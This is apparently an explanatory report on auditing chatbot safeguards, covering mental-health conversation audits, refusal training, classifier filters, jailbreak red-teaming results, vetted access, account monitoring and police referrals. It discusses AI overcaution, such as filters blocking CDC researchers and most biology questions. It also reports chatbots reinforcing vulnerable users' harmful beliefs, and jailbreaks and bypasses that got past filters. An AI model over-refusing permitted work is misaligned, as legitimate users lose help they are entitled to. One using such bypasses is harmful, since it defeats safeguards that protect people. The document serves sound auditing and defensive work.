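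Many users would not see such a notice if it were in the small print. Thirteen of the 21 had never read the privacy policies, and seven wrongly assumed that health-privacy law protected their conversations. The researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots this way, so the interviews show why people do it but not how many do. Stanley and Lettie warn that users may ignore more prominent disclaimers, and that controlled studies do not support the idea that disclaimers encourage responsible use. They think cautious wording in the chatbot's replies may work better.

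Almost any use of a general chatbot is foreseeable, so foreseeable use is too broad a criterion on its own. A reasonable threshold is evidence that many people use the chatbot in a certain way and that a bad reply could do serious harm. Requests for recipes meet the first condition but mostly not the second. Mental-health conversations and use by children meet both, and testers can examine use by children with accounts set up as children's.

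Evidence can come from the provider's logs, surveys and records of past harm. Stanley and Lettie based their list of risks on 52 incidents in a public database. In one, a Belgian man reportedly killed himself in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to. Incident records don't cover uses that have not yet caused harm, or harm that nobody has reported.

### An audit of mental-health conversations

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested nine models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama families. They defined 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities with six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The users wanted one of the following:

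- agreement with a possibly distorted belief
- permission for, or help with, something risky
- reassurance that let them avoid a problem
- a close relationship with the chatbot
- confirmation that their symptoms were nothing serious
- admiration for an extreme mental state.

Each simulated user had three conversations with each model, for a total of 810. The language model playing the user tried to draw out unsafe replies, but its instructions barred it from asking outright for steps to commit self-harm or violence. It could end a conversation before the limit of ten exchanges if it judged that the chatbot had failed.

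Another language model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures. One was an overall rating of concerning behaviour, and others covered specific failures, such as reinforcing a harmful belief, encouraging dependence or responding badly to talk of self-harm.

To check the automated scores, 27 doctors rated a sample of 375 single exchanges without knowing which model had replied or what the automated score was. Their ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41, so the automated scores matched a doctor's ratings about as well as another doctor's would, but doctors did not agree much with each other.

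That is weaker support than "clinically validated" suggests. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, also rated a third of the conversations and agreed with the automated judge more closely than they did, but had helped write the user profiles. The doctors did rate 80% of the simulated users' messages as broadly plausible or genuine.

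Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.0. GPT-5 came next with 3.0, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude models had played the users and judged the conversations, so the researchers retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still lower than any rival's in the original test. An OpenAI model also scored all 810 conversations again and got very similar results.

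One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which paid for the doctors' ratings. The researchers did not test Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot.

On average, simulated users with psychosis or mania got the most concerning replies, and those with OCD got the least concerning. But users with OCD got worse replies when they wanted a close relationship with the chatbot or help with something risky. When the researchers simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, the replies were rated much less concerning. A test with only healthy users would therefore have missed most of the problem.

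Replies also tended to get worse as a conversation went on. The researchers took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning, and the difference remained five exchanges later. An auditor who sends only single messages would miss this drift, as would a filter that checks each reply separately.

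The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the scores do not measure how often real conversations go wrong. They are more useful for finding the combinations of user and request that a provider should fix first.

The auditor still has to decide how good the replies should be. Weilnhammer and colleagues reject the standard of doing no worse than an untrained person, because chatbots are always available and people often treat them as authorities. They think chatbots should avoid systematically repeating conversational patterns known to harm vulnerable people. For one of their user profiles, an auditor might turn that into this criterion:

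> A simulated user with signs of mania asks for help with a risky plan in 50 conversations of ten exchanges each. Three psychiatrists rate every reply for harm from 1 to 10. No more than one conversation contains a reply with an average rating of 7 or higher.

Using three psychiatrists reduces the effect of one person's judgement, which matters when clinicians disagree this much.

The auditor also needs to measure over-blocking, because a chatbot could meet this criterion by answering every mention of distress with a hotline number. The auditor could simulate healthy users with ordinary problems, such as an argument at work, and count how many get a useful reply.

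## Refusals and filters

Refusals and filters fail for different reasons and providers repair them differently, so an auditor needs separate results for each.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it is given. If asked for a text message that claims to be from a bank, it would probably write one. To change this, developers give the model example requests with the answers they want, including refusals, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make such answers more likely. The model then answers many more requests, people or other models rate the answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answers more common. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes these methods and treats it as an open question whether they can make refusals robust.

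A trained model contains no list of forbidden subjects that an auditor could read. Whether it refuses is a matter of probability, so it may refuse a request nine times and write a usable scam message the tenth. An auditor should therefore send each request several times. The model also refuses more reliably when a request resembles the examples used to train refusals than when it is unfamiliar.

OpenAI tried to measure whether its current flagship model resists unfamiliar attacks as well as familiar ones. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra to resist attacks written by other models, then took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. Auditors should look for held-out tests like this, because a high refusal rate on familiar attacks may show only that the model has learned those attacks.

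Astra's refusals also depend on the user. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits for those it believes are under 18. An auditor with one ordinary adult account would not see either of these restrictions.

A model can also decline part of a request, for example by explaining how bank scams work without writing one. An auditor who counted only outright refusals would mark that explanation as a failure. OpenAI therefore scores whether a reply stays within its policy, and separately checks whether the model refuses harmless requests.

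### How a filter works

A filter scores text, and the provider's software compares the score with one or more thresholds. Suppose a fraud filter gives scores from 0 to 1, and the provider flags messages for review at 0.6 or higher and blocks them at 0.9 or higher. A message that scores 0.4 goes through, one that scores 0.7 goes through but is flagged, and one that scores 0.95 gets no answer. A score of 0.7 can be read as a 70% chance of fraud only if the provider has checked that about 70% of messages with that score are fraudulent.

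The simplest filter is a word list. It takes almost no compute, and anyone can see why it blocked a message, but it misses scams that avoid the listed words and blocks a bank's warnings about scams.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built one to block help with chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote rules for what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and replies to fit the rules, and software translated and reworded them to add variety. The classifier learned from these examples and a large pool of harmless ones. An auditor can compare the rules with the usage policy, but still has to test whether the classifier follows the rules.

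A provider can also give a general language model the rules and ask it to judge each message. This judge can use context that a word list ignores, but its judgment may depend on how the instruction is worded. Judges and classifiers aren't sharply distinct, because Anthropic's classifiers are also language models, with extra training. Sharma and colleagues preferred extra training to instructions alone because it let them fix weaknesses systematically and could reduce costs.

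An input filter can stop a request before the model processes it, but doesn't have access to the answer the model would have given. An output filter checks the answer, but an answer like "yes, about twice that much" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. After each word or piece of a word, Anthropic's first output filter estimated how likely the whole reply was to be harmful, and it stopped the reply once that score passed the threshold, though the user could already have read the text up to that point.

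In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced these two filters with one that scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This closed some gaps but required about 50% more computing. They then offset this increase with a probe, a classifier that uses very little computing and works on the model's internal activations as the model writes. The probe checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the filter.

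### How Fable 5's cyber filter sorts requests

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters for several subjects. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of the cybersecurity filter, which sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
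| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but still block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

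"Dual-use" requests are ones that both attackers and defenders have reason to make. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests it considers probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

After researchers at Amazon reported a way past the filter, Anthropic retrained it. The new version blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it does not show how well the filter handles new ones.

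An auditor should grade the four categories separately. Blocking a routine security scan is consistent with Anthropic's design but still fails a legitimate user, and a single error rate would not show that such blocks are a design choice. The right answers can also change without any change to the filter. Anthropic aims to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't find, so a request that belongs in the high-risk category today may belong in the low-risk one after a competitor's next release. An auditor who reused last year's test set would then count correct answers as errors.

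The cyber filter doesn't cover fraud that involves no malware or other cyber element. An auditor who tested it with the bank messages would probably be testing the wrong filter. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the subjects the cyber filter leaves out, and the auditor would need to ask whether fraud is one of them.

When a safeguard blocks a request, Fable models often pass it to a less capable model, which answers instead of a refusal being given, though Anthropic blocks some requests outright. Auditors therefore have to record which model replied. Anthropic intends users to see when this happens, but at launch one safeguard, on requests about developing advanced language models, was hidden from them. Anthropic made it visible after criticism and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Fortune (2026) reported. An outsider testing a model with a hidden safeguard could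 easily mistake the safeguard's effects for limits in the model's ability.

### Published detection rates, false alarms and costs

Anthropic has published more figures than most providers. In automated tests of its first-generation filters, jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against refusals alone and 4.4% of the time with filters added. The filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

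Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none found a single approach that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions about weapons. But the prototype refused far more legitimate requests than the later filters. An auditor who quotes the result from human attackers alongside the later filters' low false-alarm rate would therefore wrongly imply that one system achieved both.

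Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four successive designs. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
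| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a filter combined with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the last design adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, which makes it much cheaper than the earlier ones. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on testers finding only one successful attack in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, they would have expected about four, and if attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. Skilled testers working outside the paid programme also broke the third design across the whole set of questions, using substantial effort and automated tools.

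Anthropic presents its newer filter's false-alarm rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so much of the drop probably comes from different settings, models or traffic. They measured the 0.05% over a month of real messages to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the filter scoring messages in the background. The figure counts everything the filter would have refused, including any real misuse.

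Anthropic's own staff produced all these results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives an outside view of a different provider, describing tests of an OpenAI model from June 2026. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems on the same test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. These percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's because SecureBio used a set of prompts with different levels of risk, while Anthropic's testers were trying to break the filters.

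All of this work is about weapons. Scam texts resemble ordinary business writing much more closely than weapons questions resemble homework, so a fraud filter may not work as well.

### Testing the layers alone and together

An auditor with enough access can run the same harmful requests with no safeguards, with only refusals, with only filters, and with both. Turning off refusals requires a version of the model without refusal training. SecureBio had such a version when it tested what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and OpenAI switched off its biology filters for those tests.

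The output filter is hard to test without a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, the filter receives only five harmful replies to check. Auditors can instead give the filter harmful replies written in advance, but these may differ from what the model would write.

Providers' published results may cover only one set-up. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without its production filters, and acknowledges in the system card that the tests measure only one layer of protection. Testing without filters is the right way to find weak refusals, but it probably makes the finished product look easier to break than it is.

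It is tempting to calculate the combined result from separate ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 100, a miss rate of 10%, and the filter alone misses 50, or 5%. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%, so only five requests should get past both. But this works only if the filter is no more likely to miss the requests that the model answered than the ones it refused. The correct formula is:

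share that gets through = share the model answers × share of those that the filter misses

If 40 of the filter's 50 misses are among the 100 requests that the model answered, the filter misses 40% of those requests. The combined miss rate is then 10% × 40% = 4%, eight times the 0.5% we get by multiplying the overall miss rates of the model and the filter.

A filter and a model are likely to fail on the same inputs when they learned from similar data, or when both are weak in the same language. A determined attacker makes this worse by searching for inputs that get past every safeguard at once.

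Cunningham and colleagues compared how different filters scored the same attacks. Scores from two separate classifiers agreed more closely than scores from the probe and a separate classifier. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though one of the two classifiers took more compute to run than the probe. An auditor can check two layers for overlap directly by listing the inputs each one missed and counting how many appear on both lists.

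The auditor should also run the tests at several thresholds and report both error rates at each. To compare filters fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. At that setting, the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, so filters with the same refusal rate on general traffic can differ in how often they refuse harmless requests from users such as chemists.

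That is a good reason to report results by category, and languages need the same treatment. Imagine a filter that catches 931 of 970 harmful messages in English and 18 of 30 in Swahili. Its overall detection rate is 95%, but it misses two in five of the Swahili messages. Thirty messages are too few to be precise about the problem, so the auditor should add more before reporting a rate. The auditor needs harmless messages in Swahili too, because a filter that has learned little Swahili may err in both directions. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results by category of biological risk, along with false alarms on harmless prompts. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy.)

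Finally, the auditor has to check that the tested version is the one customers get. The model's name isn't enough to confirm this, because filters can change without the name changing. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cyber filter within a month of launch and its biology filter in August, both under the same model name. The auditor should record the date and the filter's version and thresholds, and compare them with the live settings. GovAI also wants a separate judgement for each major way of offering a model, because safeguards may differ between platforms and levels of access.

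The software around a filter needs testing as well. During Sharma and colleagues' red teaming, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after the filter had flagged harmful text. This made it look as if one participant had beaten the filter completely. A test of the filter alone would have missed the error.

### Why most flags are wrong

Only 10% of the flags from the shoe shop's topic filter were correct, because off-topic requests were rare. Malicious conversations can be much rarer. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that detects 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones would flag 95 malicious conversations and about 50,000 legitimate ones, so only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct.

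Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described. The other rows use invented error rates for the same filter at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Malicious conversations flagged, of 100 | Legitimate conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99 | 400,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.6 | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
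| 0.9 | 70 | 4,000 | 1.7% |

Whether a provider should block automatically at 0.6 depends on the harm a block prevents and how it affects legitimate users. If the 100 users want help with a biological weapon and a false alarm means an answer from a slightly weaker model, 50,000 false alarms may be justified. They are harder to justify if the filter stops 95 people from writing scam texts that they could write by hand. One flag should not be enough to close an account in either case, let alone call the police, because almost everyone punished would be innocent.

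Human review can reduce the errors but doesn't remove them. Reviewing the 50,000 flags at five minutes each would take one person about two years of full-time work. If the reviewers confirmed 90% of the malicious conversations and wrongly confirmed only 2% of the legitimate ones, they would still pass on about 1,000 legitimate conversations with 86 malicious ones. The provider therefore needs evidence beyond the flagged conversation, such as the account's behaviour over time, before acting on an account.

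The rarity of malicious conversations also limits what an auditor can learn from logs. Reviewing a sample of flags gives a fair estimate of how many flags are correct. But the filter in the example missed five malicious conversations among more than 9.9 million unflagged ones, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would almost certainly include none of the five. To estimate the detection rate, the auditor has to send harmful test messages and count how many the filter catches.

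The auditor should also ask whether the provider measures false alarms per message or per conversation. A rate of 0.5% per message is much worse than 0.5% per conversation. If errors were independent, a legitimate conversation of 20 messages would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm at the per-message rate.

### The same question from a nurse and a poisoner

Better classifiers won't solve every case, because a filter sees only text. A nurse who asks what dose of a common medicine is dangerous may use exactly the same words as someone who plans to poison a relative, and no threshold can separate identical messages. A stated job isn't reliable evidence, because the poisoner could also claim to be a nurse.

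Biology has many such cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

In 2026, Anthropic cut off several users whose work looked close to bioweapons research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that it didn't know whether they meant to make a weapon. In each of the five cases it described, Anthropic suspected the researchers had links to a government or military in a country it bans, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. Those suspicions were about who the users were, which a filter could not have judged from a single request.

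When a developer reports that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, that normally means 95% of the requests somebody labelled harmful. The label describes the request, not the person who sent it. For the medicine question, the auditor can ask whether the filter follows the provider's rule and whether the rule is sensible, but nobody can measure how often the filter correctly distinguishes nurses from poisoners.

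A provider that can't tell which users are planning a poisoning can still limit what its chatbot reveals. The model might explain the signs of an overdose and when to call for help, but decline to discuss how to hide one. That reply serves most people who ask, although a toxicologist might need more.

### Over-blocking

Cautious filters often cause the most trouble for professionals whose work is closest to the danger. In 2026, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

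Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but wanted people in other fields to be able to use the model sooner. The online education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. The lower score is a poor measure of the model's knowledge of science, but a student who needs an answer would notice the difference.

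In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In its own tests, the change cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new filter would "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement doesn't include the detection rates before and after the change, which an auditor would want.

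OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some users who asked about weapons and poisons got step-by-step guides. An auditor who finds an instruction to refuse less should ask what evidence of over-blocking prompted it, and whether anyone measured how much harmful content it let through.

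A low overall rate of wrongful blocking can hide a much higher rate in one profession. If virologists hold 1,000 of a chatbot's 10 million conversations and the filter wrongly blocks 400 of those 1,000, the rate for virologists is 40%, but these errors add only 0.004 percentage points to the overall rate. The auditor should therefore ask people in the affected professions to write realistic requests from their own work, and report a separate rate for each profession. Complaints are also useful, but they leave out users who switched to another chatbot without complaining.

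### Vetted access and how to audit it

Providers handle dual-use requests mainly by checking the person or organisation, then relaxing the safeguards for those who pass. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. It offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their governance, biosafety and security. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its mainstream models, asks applicants about their organisation and what they plan to do.

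OpenAI has gone further with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for access since September 2026. OpenAI trained version 5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and describes trusted access as the primary safeguard. A mistake in vetting therefore matters much more for GPT-Rosalind than for a model that would still refuse such questions.

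Anthropic's verification programme for the life sciences offers models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic's Fable models still block professional biology work, but the company has begun enrolling life-science professionals in a scheme, developed with the US government, that gives them access to its Mythos-class models. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

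When a provider vets users for access, an audit has to examine the people sending messages as well as the text. With the provider's agreement, an auditor could submit applications from invented laboratories, or from real ones with false staff lists, and count how many the provider approves. The auditor should also check who uses each approved account, because a careful review of a university achieves little if a former student's password still works or a whole department shares one login.

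The relaxed service needs its own safeguard tests. A virologist may need less restricted answers about viruses, but not about ransomware, so the auditor should confirm that approval for one subject leaves the other filters unchanged. GovAI recommends that providers add other oversight when they relax a model's restrictions for vetted researchers. The auditor should ask what that oversight is and whether anyone carries it out.

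Vetting can also wrongly exclude legitimate users. OpenAI's special access programme is only for institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, which could exclude small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries. Speed matters too, because a six-week approval process would be little use to disease researchers during an outbreak. An auditor can check how long applications take, who gets turned down and whether there is a faster route in an emergency.

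## Monitoring and enforcement

A former student with a working password can misuse a virologist's approved account long after the provider vetted it, and a filter that scores one conversation at a time may miss the misuse. Monitoring is more likely to catch it because reviewers can look at the account's whole history. But monitoring is hard for outsiders to test, since users see almost none of it.

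### From flag to ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems scan conversations and account behaviour using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then read what the systems flag, with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules.

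If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI investigates the most worrying cases further, and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced warnings for ChatGPT users who look for child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company removes the flagged conversation, pauses access for 24 hours and points the user to specialist help. Repeated violations can bring longer restrictions, then closure of the account or a report to the authorities. An auditor can check in the records whether later violations bring heavier penalties than the first. Sending test messages would be the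 wrong method, because asking for such material could itself be a crime.

To ban a person's other accounts, a provider has to identify them. Shared payment cards, phone numbers and devices are fairly strong evidence. A shared internet address is weak evidence, since everyone in a student residence may have the same one. An auditor should therefore ask what evidence the provider requires before it bans an account for being linked to another.

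### Cases from OpenAI's threat reports

Some providers publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. The table summarises four cases from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026).

| Operation | Signs that OpenAI describes | Action | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scam aimed at Indonesian men | A few users said they worked in scams; one kind of request was for tax advice, with "scammer" as the occupation | Banned a cluster of accounts and one API customer | Perhaps hundreds of targets at a time, judging by the scammers' own messages |
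| Fake law firms offering to recover scam victims' money | No evidence of law licences; street addresses that do not appear to exist | Banned a cluster of accounts | Some victims may have lost thousands of dollars |
| Emails offering US officials and analysts paid consulting | Prompts in Chinese, mostly during mainland business hours, through VPNs, which hide a user's location | Banned a small set of accounts | No evidence that anyone replied |
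| Articles promoting Russia's interests in Africa | A lead from Meta, which owns Facebook | Banned one account; Meta banned linked Facebook pages | Little reach on social media, but African news sites published some articles |

The lead from Meta started the investigation into the African articles. For the two scams, OpenAI describes what the accounts did but not how it first noticed them. An auditor should ask how OpenAI found them, because a provider that relies mostly on tips will miss misuse that leaves no trace on other platforms.

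Investigating one case of misuse can also reveal a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a wider Russian campaign built around a self-described expert community in Israel.

These reports cover only misuse that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. If a provider bans 100 fraud rings, there may have been 110 in total or 10,000. Fraudsters who tell the chatbot that they are scammers are probably easier to catch than most. The harm is also uncertain, because OpenAI relied largely on what the scammers typed and could not verify their claims about victims or income.

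A rise in the number of abuse reports doesn't by itself show that a chatbot's safeguards have improved. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. If that number rises next year, the cause could be more abuse, better detection or more users.

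Early results from OpenAI's new image classifier include two measures that are easily confused. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, which is the share of flags that were right. SafetyKit, another early user, measured the detection rate and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

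### Detection that comes too late

An auditor needs three measures of monitoring:

- The detection rate is the share of misuse cases that the provider notices.
- Time to detection runs from the first message that breaks the rules to the first flag.
- Harm done before action is what the user obtains before the provider stops them.

Suppose 20 fraudsters each collect 50 scam texts an hour for one eight-hour day, then stop. Provider A notices 19 of them but takes three days to suspend an account. Provider B notices only 14 but suspends each after an hour.

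| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 70% |
| Time from first scam text to suspension | 3 days | 1 hour |
| Texts obtained by detected users | 7,600 | 700 |
| Texts obtained by undetected users | 400 | 2,400 |
| All texts obtained | 8,000 | 3,100 |

Provider A has the better detection rate but prevented none of the texts. Its suspensions have some value, because the fraudsters will need new accounts next time and A could warn the banks. Still, B did far more to limit this round of fraud.

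The auditor should also find out which step of the response took the most time. If A's systems flagged the accounts within ten minutes but the flags then waited three days for a reviewer, A needs more reviewers, or a rule that automatically suspends some accounts until someone has looked at them, rather than a better classifier.

### Planting test accounts

To measure a detection rate, the auditor has to know about misuse that the provider missed, and the most direct way to do this is to stage some misuse. A few senior people at the provider agree to the test, but the reviewers don't know about it. The auditor writes scripts for different kinds of misuse, such as a fraudster who works through one long day and another who sends a few requests an evening for two weeks. Testers open accounts as customers would and follow the scripts, recording the time of every message. Afterwards, the provider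 supplies the times of any flags, reviews and suspensions.

The accounts have to look ordinary in other ways. If testers open 20 accounts on one laptop in an afternoon, the provider may suspend them all for that reason, and the auditor will learn nothing about how well the provider detects fraud. Someone who knows about the test must be able to stop any report about the accounts before it reaches the police.

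Some scripts should portray innocent users whose requests might sound malicious, such as a crime novelist or a bank employee preparing fraud training. The auditor needs to know how often the provider suspends people like them.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the provider detects 16 of 20 planted fraudsters, its detection rate on those scripts is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. The result also applies only to misuse that resembles the scripts, and real fraudsters may be more careful than the testers or much less careful.

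The scripts should include requests that the model refuses, because a refused user may carry on elsewhere. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report that clearly described the same campaign. A provider that does nothing beyond refusing would miss the chance to investigate such a user after the first request.

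Once the provider has suspended the planted fraudster accounts, the testers can try to return. They change one identifying detail at a time and record how long each new account lasts. If a new email address is enough to get back in, a suspension delays a fraudster by a few minutes.

### Checking the reviewers

Planted accounts show whether the process works from end to end, but not always why it fails. To find out why, the auditor traces a sample of real flags from alert to decision. Each record should show which system raised the flag, when a reviewer opened it, what the reviewer could see, what they decided and why, and when the penalty took effect. It makes sense to sample dismissed flags, escalated flags and bans separately, since bans may be so rare that a simple random sample contains hardly any. The auditor should also work backwards from a list of bans to find any with no recorded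 reason.

Auditors can also check other promises against records. For example, Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns, so an auditor could list the patterns Anthropic's staff identified and check whether the company reported each one.

A second reviewer should repeat a sample of decisions without seeing the first reviewer's answers. The overall rate of agreement can be misleading because reviewers dismiss most flags. Suppose each reviewer acts on 20 of the same 200 flags, but only 10 of the flags they act on are the same. They agree on 180 flags, or 90%, even though the second reviewer would have let off half the users the first one penalised.

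Workload is a likely cause of such disagreements. A reviewer who must clear 400 flags in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough time to recognise a scene from a novel, but not to read two months of conversations. Better detection tools can help. OpenAI estimated that its new image classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while still finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America. Reviewers could then spend almost twice as long on each image.

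The auditor should check how long appeals take, how many succeed and whether someone other than the original reviewer decides them. A low success rate could mean either that the bans were right or that staff rarely overrule a colleague. If the provider has suspended the planted novelist's account, appealing that suspension is a better test, because the auditor knows that the novelist did nothing wrong.

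### When to call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user's account for possible violence. Employees reviewed the conversations and the company blocked the account, but it did not contact the police (The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*). OpenAI had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold, according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

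In February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured about 25 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)). Six of the dead were at a school. OpenAI's monitoring found the account about eight months before the attack, so it did well if judged only by detection rate and time to detection. The dispute is about how the company responded after finding the account.

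OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister that it would make its criteria for sharing data with the authorities more flexible. By 26 February, it was saying that under its changed rules it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026)). Under the criteria OpenAI described in April, a threat can qualify even if the user never states the target, means and timing. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

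Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. In September, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California, alleging that the company chose not to warn the police. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has tested the claims or applied such a duty to warn to an AI company.

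OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not listed the figures it will include. The number of referrals that police found groundless would be among the most useful figures for an auditor.

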